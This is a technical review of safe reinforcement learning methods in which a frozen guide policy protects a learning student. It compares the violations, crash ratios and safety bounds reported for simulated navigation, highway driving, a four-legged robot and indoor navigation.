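The main argument for removing the guide is that it reduces performance. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a shield that replaces actions at deployment can force the robot into safe but inefficient behaviour. SaGui's guide would reduce performance more than most shields, because it has no information about the goal and keeps control until the episode ends. If the student takes an unsafe step in 20% of episodes, on average halfway through, and the guide earns nothing after that, the robot loses about 10% of its return. With a budget of 25, most of those takeovers would be unnecessary.

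The guide can also be less safe than the student it protects. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the guide's average cost was more than twice that of the trained student, which had adapted to the target task. A takeover by the guide could therefore raise the cost from some states, which would make the residual dependence negative.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the best policy that respects the constraints while a filter keeps it inside a safe set, so permanent protection need not limit performance. Because the agent learns with the filter in place, the result also addresses the common complaint that a policy unaware of its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions. The result doesn't extend to SaGui's guide, which acts only after an unsafe step and then stops pursuing the goal.

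Testing can't replace a backup. Rare crashes may not occur in 100 test episodes, and conditions after deployment may differ from those in the test. Huang and colleagues' student had a crash ratio of 0.01 or 0.02 in its own simulator, but 0.09 when they replayed recorded traffic from a California highway. Some of those crashes may have happened because the recorded vehicles couldn't react to the student's car. Students trained by the other methods did worse, with ratios from 0.10 to 0.39.

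When small costs add up over an episode, it is probably best to keep the guide but let it take over later. With a budget of 25 and a guide whose expected future cost is at most 5 from any state, the guide could wait until the student's 20th unsafe step and still keep the expected total within budget. The guide would then rarely take over from a student that can recover by itself, so it would reduce performance only slightly. Engineers would still need to measure the student's cost without the guide, because a sensor fault could disable the takeover rule when the student needs it.

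If a single unsafe step would be disastrous, a guide that takes over only after one occurs cannot protect the robot, no matter how long it stays available. In that case the robot needs a filter or critic that predicts danger. The drone results suggest training the student with that protection in place and a substantial penalty for relying on it.

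## Violations during learning in the published experiments

Testing the student alone measures the risk that remains after training. The cost of the behaviour policy measures the harm done during training, but published studies often show this cost only as curves and give exact figures only for the finished policies.

### Which methods kept within budget

Yang and colleagues made a detailed comparison of costs during training. They plotted the behaviour policy's average episode cost in the Static, Semi-Dynamic and Dynamic navigation tasks, which have budgets of 5, 8 and 25. Each method ran with ten random seeds. Besides SaGui's two variants, control-switch and linear decay, they tested:

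- SAC-λ, learning from scratch.
- Constrained policy optimization (CPO), also learning from scratch. CPO is an on-policy algorithm that looks for a better policy only in a small neighbourhood of the current one, so that it can enforce the cost constraint.
- SAC-λ and CPO after pre-training in a task that rewarded them for distance moved, the same bonus that SaGui's guide receives.
- EGPO, with an expert that had already learned the target task.

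Only control-switch and EGPO stayed safe throughout training. When SAC-λ and CPO learned from scratch, they exceeded the budget at first. They later found safe policies in the Static and Semi-Dynamic tasks, but not in the Dynamic task, where eight hazards change position between episodes. Pre-training did not keep SAC-λ or CPO safe, and linear decay failed in the two harder tasks.

In both methods that stayed safe (EGPO in its altered form), a policy that stays fixed during training takes over after an unsafe step. Since imitation without takeovers failed early in training even in the Static task, the takeover rule probably does more than imitation to keep early episodes safe.

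The pre-trained algorithms are a fairer comparison for SaGui than the ones that learned from scratch, because they were also trained in a source task first. They had an advantage over SaGui, since their source task included the lidar readings for the goal. EGPO had a larger advantage because its expert could already reach the goal, but control-switch quickly found policies that performed about as well.

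Yang and colleagues present these results as curves, with shaded bands for the standard deviation. The curves show which methods became unsafe, but the paper gives no count of unsafe steps, no figures for how far the other methods exceeded the budget, and no value for the safety jump-start, a measure it introduced.

### Why pre-trained policies became unsafe

Yang and colleagues infer that a policy trained for one reward has difficulty adapting to another. The difficulty was clearest for SAC-λ, which started the target task with a reward critic that had learned to predict distance. They did not test this explanation separately, but simple arithmetic shows how a critic trained on the earlier reward could make adapting harder.

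Suppose a robot moves 2 cm per step. With γ = 0.99, its discounted future distance is 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2 metres, so the critic values this behaviour at 2. In the target task the reward is progress towards the goal, so the correct value of driving in circles is zero. But the critic's next training target is 0 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, because the target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state. Even if the critic fits every target perfectly, its estimate is still about 0.73 after 100 rounds. Until the estimate fades, training pushes the policy towards fast movement whether or not it leads to the goal.

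The safety multiplier can also be wrong for the new reward. Suppose a route through a hazard adds 1 metre of distance and has a safety cost of 5. During pre-training, with a multiplier β of 0.25, the route scores 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.25, so the robot avoids it. In the target task, the same route leads to the goal and earns a reward of 3. With β still at 0.25, it scores 3 − 1.25 = 1.75, and the robot drives through the hazard until β rises above 0.6.

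Resetting β or the critic might reduce these problems, but training would still change the pre-trained policy, so after enough updates the robot would no longer have the safe policy it started with. SaGui freezes the guide and trains a separate student, so the guide's behavior stays the same no matter what the student learns from the new reward.

The one exception to the poor results was CPO in the Static task, which has a single hazard and a fixed goal. Pre-training greatly improved CPO's finished policy there, but in the other two tasks it brought no obvious improvement and sometimes seemed to make the policy worse.

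### Highway driving, simulated and recorded

Huang and colleagues also included pre-training in their lane-changing comparison. One baseline, fine-tuning, copies the guide's policy into the student and continues training. The other baselines were EGPO, SAC-λ, and PPO-Lag, which adds a safety multiplier to proximal policy optimization, an on-policy algorithm. The researchers trained each method for 500,000 steps in the simulated target task.

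During training, the average cost of Huang and colleagues' method fell quickly and was the lowest for most of the run. Its crash ratio also stayed low. SAC-λ's cost was much higher, and PPO-Lag's was lower than SAC-λ's but clearly above that of Huang and colleagues' method. The fine-tuned policy's cost was relatively high. EGPO's was fairly low but barely changed.

Huang and colleagues define a cost limit, but their table of settings gives no value for it. These curves therefore show which method had the lower cost during training, but not whether any method violated its constraint.

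The precise figures come from tests of the policies after training, with 100 episodes per random seed. The table gives the results in medium simulated traffic and in a second test, where the simulator replayed recorded vehicle movements from US Highway 101 in California.

| Method | Cost, simulated traffic | Cost, recorded traffic | Crash ratio, simulated | Crash ratio, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
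| Huang and colleagues' method | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| EGPO | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.68 | 1.08 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| SAC-λ | 1.69 | 2.31 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Their method had the best result in every column, but on recorded traffic it crashed only slightly less often than the other methods that used a guide or a guide's policy. In the simulator, its crash ratio was a third of the fine-tuned policy's. On the recorded highway, the ratios were 0.09 and 0.10, a difference of one crash per 100 episodes. Its advantage over PPO-Lag also shrank, from 75% fewer crashes across the three simulated traffic densities to 40% fewer on the recorded highway.

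Huang and colleagues' student crashed about nine times as often on recorded traffic as in medium simulated traffic, but its average reward was almost the same (47.64 and 47.34). A designer who looked only at reward would have concluded that the policy transferred well.

The tests in recorded traffic used finished policies, so they don't show how many crashes would occur if a student learned in that traffic. The guide would face the same unfamiliar vehicles as the student, and Huang and colleagues report no result for the guide in recorded traffic.

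Fine-tuning did better here than pre-training did in the navigation tasks. In medium traffic, it led to fewer crashes than SAC-λ or PPO-Lag, which learned from scratch. One possible reason is that the highway guide had already been trained to drive fast, which the target task also rewards.

### Falls on a physical robot

The most direct evidence on learning outside a simulator comes from a robot with four legs. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*,

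 the guide returns the robot to a stable stance, and the student learns a new way of moving. (The first author is Tsung-Yen Yang, not SaGui's Qisong Yang.) The robot was a Unitree A1, which weighs 12.7 kg. A fall means that the body's height drops below 10 centimetres.

The guide takes over before a fall. The trigger is a set of warning signs:

- The body is lower than 20 centimetres or higher than 30.
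- It tilts by more than about 15 degrees.
- It moves sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second.
- It rolls faster than 0.5 radians per second.

In simulation, the guide returns control once a simplified physics model predicts that the student will stay clear of these conditions for a short time. On the physical robot, this prediction took too much computation, so each takeover lasted one second. As in Recovery RL, the program stores the action the student proposed. It also subtracts 1 from the reward, which teaches the student to avoid takeovers.

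Yang, Zhang and colleagues report the falls for three tasks:

- Walking with less energy: no falls in 45 minutes of training.
- Walking with the feet close together, as on a catwalk: no falls in 29 minutes.
- Balancing on two legs: fewer than five falls in 28 minutes.

The robot learned to use 34% less energy than with its normal trot and to place its feet about 41% closer together on the catwalk. It also learned to keep its balance on two legs for up to four jumps, compared with two for the policy it had learned in simulation.

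These are short trials. If the robot fell at a steady average rate of once every 15 minutes, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 45 minutes without a fall. A higher rate is therefore unlikely, but several falls per hour are still possible. For two-leg balance, four falls in 28 minutes would be one every seven minutes.

The guide's share of control also differed between tasks. In the energy-saving task it fell from 20% of steps to nearly zero, so by the end the student was walking almost unaided. In the two-leg task it fell only from about 82.5% to 67.5%, so the low number of falls there mostly reflects the guide's ability.

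There is no direct comparison with an unguided robot. Yang, Zhang and colleagues left most of the other algorithms out of the physical trials because they couldn't collect, without a fall, the ten episodes needed for a single update. They did test Recovery RL on the catwalk task. The robot didn't fall before the first update under either method, but Recovery RL's guide controlled 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for the guide in their own method. In this small sample the two methods were equally safe, but Recovery RL's student got less practice.

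### What the simulated falls add

In the simulated version of the experiment, a heavier robot called the Laikago fell often enough to show the trade-off between safety and learning. On the catwalk task, it fell 335 times in 13,600 training episodes (2.46%), compared with 603 falls for Recovery RL. It fell in 7.19% of episodes when balancing on two legs and in 9.50% when pacing, a gait in which both legs on the same side move together. Across the four tasks, Yang, Zhang and colleagues report 48.6% fewer falls on average than the other methods.

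A longer prediction before the guide returned control reduced the falls further, from 551 with no prediction to 204 with a prediction of about a third of a second. The number of steps under the guide rose from about 106,000 to 194,000, and the average reward fell slightly, from 1,517 to 1,433. A stricter trigger cut the falls from 335 to 275, but it also cut the reward from 1,575 to 677 because the guide kept interrupting the student.

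The physical trials are limited evidence about guides trained by reinforcement learning, because they used a different kind of guide. In simulation, the guide was a neural network trained under random pushes. On the real robot, Yang, Zhang and colleagues instead used a controller that plans movements with a physics model, which worked better. Engineers had tuned this controller in simulation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that it transferred better because it has fewer adjustable parameters.

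Yang, Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the trigger on the physical robot, using a policy that moved at random, until the guide could prevent falls. The reported counts cover only the learning runs, so they would leave out any falls during this adjustment. Anyone repeating the method on an expensive robot would have to include that stage in the risk. Even after the adjustment, the guide occasionally failed to prevent a fall, which they attribute to flaws in both the guide and the trigger.

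Their theorem bounds how much an inaccurate physics model can worsen task performance in systems with linear dynamics, but it does not bound the number of falls.

### A guarantee for rooms the robot has never entered

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) puts a laboratory stage between the simulator and the real world. The laboratory stage is more realistic than the first simulator, and safety matters more there. The robot navigates indoors using its own camera. A performance policy learns the task, and a backup policy learns to stay safe. As the performance policy explores, a safety critic evaluates its actions, and the backup policy overrides those rated too dangerous.

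The backup policy and its critic learn through Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The critic estimates how close the robot will come to failure at the worst moment ahead, instead of adding up costs over time as an ordinary cost critic does, so a period of safe behavior can't offset a collision.

For the move to the real world, the guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how well a randomly chosen policy will do in new environments on the basis of its results in known ones. A standard bound of this kind is

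expected safety in new environments ≥ average safety in N known environments − √((K + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N).

Safety here is a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of environments the robot gets through without a collision. K measures how far training has moved the distribution of policies from a starting distribution fixed in advance, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. Suppose the robot is safe in 90% of the known environments, K is 5 and δ is 0.01. The bound then guarantees about 82% safety in new environments if there are 1,000 known ones, but only about 65% if there are 100.

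*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* reports bounds of 70–90% for expected performance and safety. If the safety bound is 80%, the robot could fail in one out of five new environments. The guarantee also holds only if the new environments come from the same distribution as the known ones, so a robot that has practised in offices has no guarantee in a warehouse.

The guarantee from Hsu and colleagues covers the average result of policies that have finished training. Unlike a cost budget during learning, it does not limit collisions while a student adapts to a particular building. Hsu and colleagues tested the robot in ten real indoor spaces with the backup policy still able to override the performance policy, so the trials tested the two policies together, not the performance policy alone.

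More recent hardware trials tested only finished policies. The 2025 race car and four-legged robot policies from As and colleagues did no learning on the physical machines, and neither did the 2026 drone policy that flew ten test paths.

### The results side by side

The studies count different events as violations, so the figures in this table can't be ranked against one another.

| Study | Target setting | What counted as a violation | Violations during learning | Student tested alone? |
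|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (SaGui) | Simulated navigation, three tasks | Average episode cost above 5, 8 or 25 | None on average with control-switch; early violations by SAC-λ and CPO | Yes, 100 episodes after each epoch |
| Huang and colleagues | Simulated highway | No stated budget; cost for short time headway, with crashes counted separately | Lowest average cost for most of training; low crash ratio | Not stated explicitly |
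| Daoudi and colleagues | Three simulated control tasks | Entering a catastrophic state | None reported for the methods in which the guide acts | No, the guide stays in the system |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | Physical Unitree A1 | A fall | 0 in 45 minutes, 0 in 29 minutes, fewer than 5 in 28 minutes | No separate test reported |
| Hsu and colleagues | Ten real indoor spaces | Unsafe states, such as hitting an obstacle | No learning in the real spaces; lower bounds of 70–90% for finished policies | No, the backup policy stayed active |

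SaGui gives the clearest record of violations both during learning and when the student acts alone, but only in simulation. For learning on a physical machine, the clearest record comes from the legged robot work, which did not include a separate test of the student.

### What averages and simulators can hide

An average over random seeds can stay within budget even if one run was very unsafe, which matters to someone with a single physical robot, who gets only one run. Suppose the cost budget is 25 per episode and there are ten runs. Nine have a cost of 10 per episode and the tenth has a cost of 130. The average is 22, which is within budget. The standard deviation is 36, so a shaded band of one standard deviation around the average would extend to 58 and give some warning, but it wouldn't show whether one run was terrible or several were moderately bad.

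Daoudi and colleagues make bad runs even harder to spot. Their curves are smoothed averages of five runs, with bands of only half a standard deviation. Each point shows the return in five test episodes, so a catastrophe during an epoch's 1,000 training steps would not necessarily appear in the curve. For tasks in which the agent must never enter a catastrophic state, a count of catastrophes in every training run would be more informative.

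A budget also allows some harm by design. In SaGui's Dynamic task, the behaviour policy can take 25,000 unsafe steps over 1,000 episodes without a violation. That would be far too many if each unsafe step were a fall like the A1's.

Most of the "real" target tasks run in a second simulator. Yang and colleagues gave the target task the same physics as the source task. When Zubia and colleagues changed the mass and friction, many guides exceeded the budget. Huang and colleagues used recorded traffic but simulated the student's car and its physics.

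All these experiments involve real or simulated robots or vehicles, so they provide no evidence on whether a guide would keep a language-model agent safe when it moves from a sandbox to real tools.
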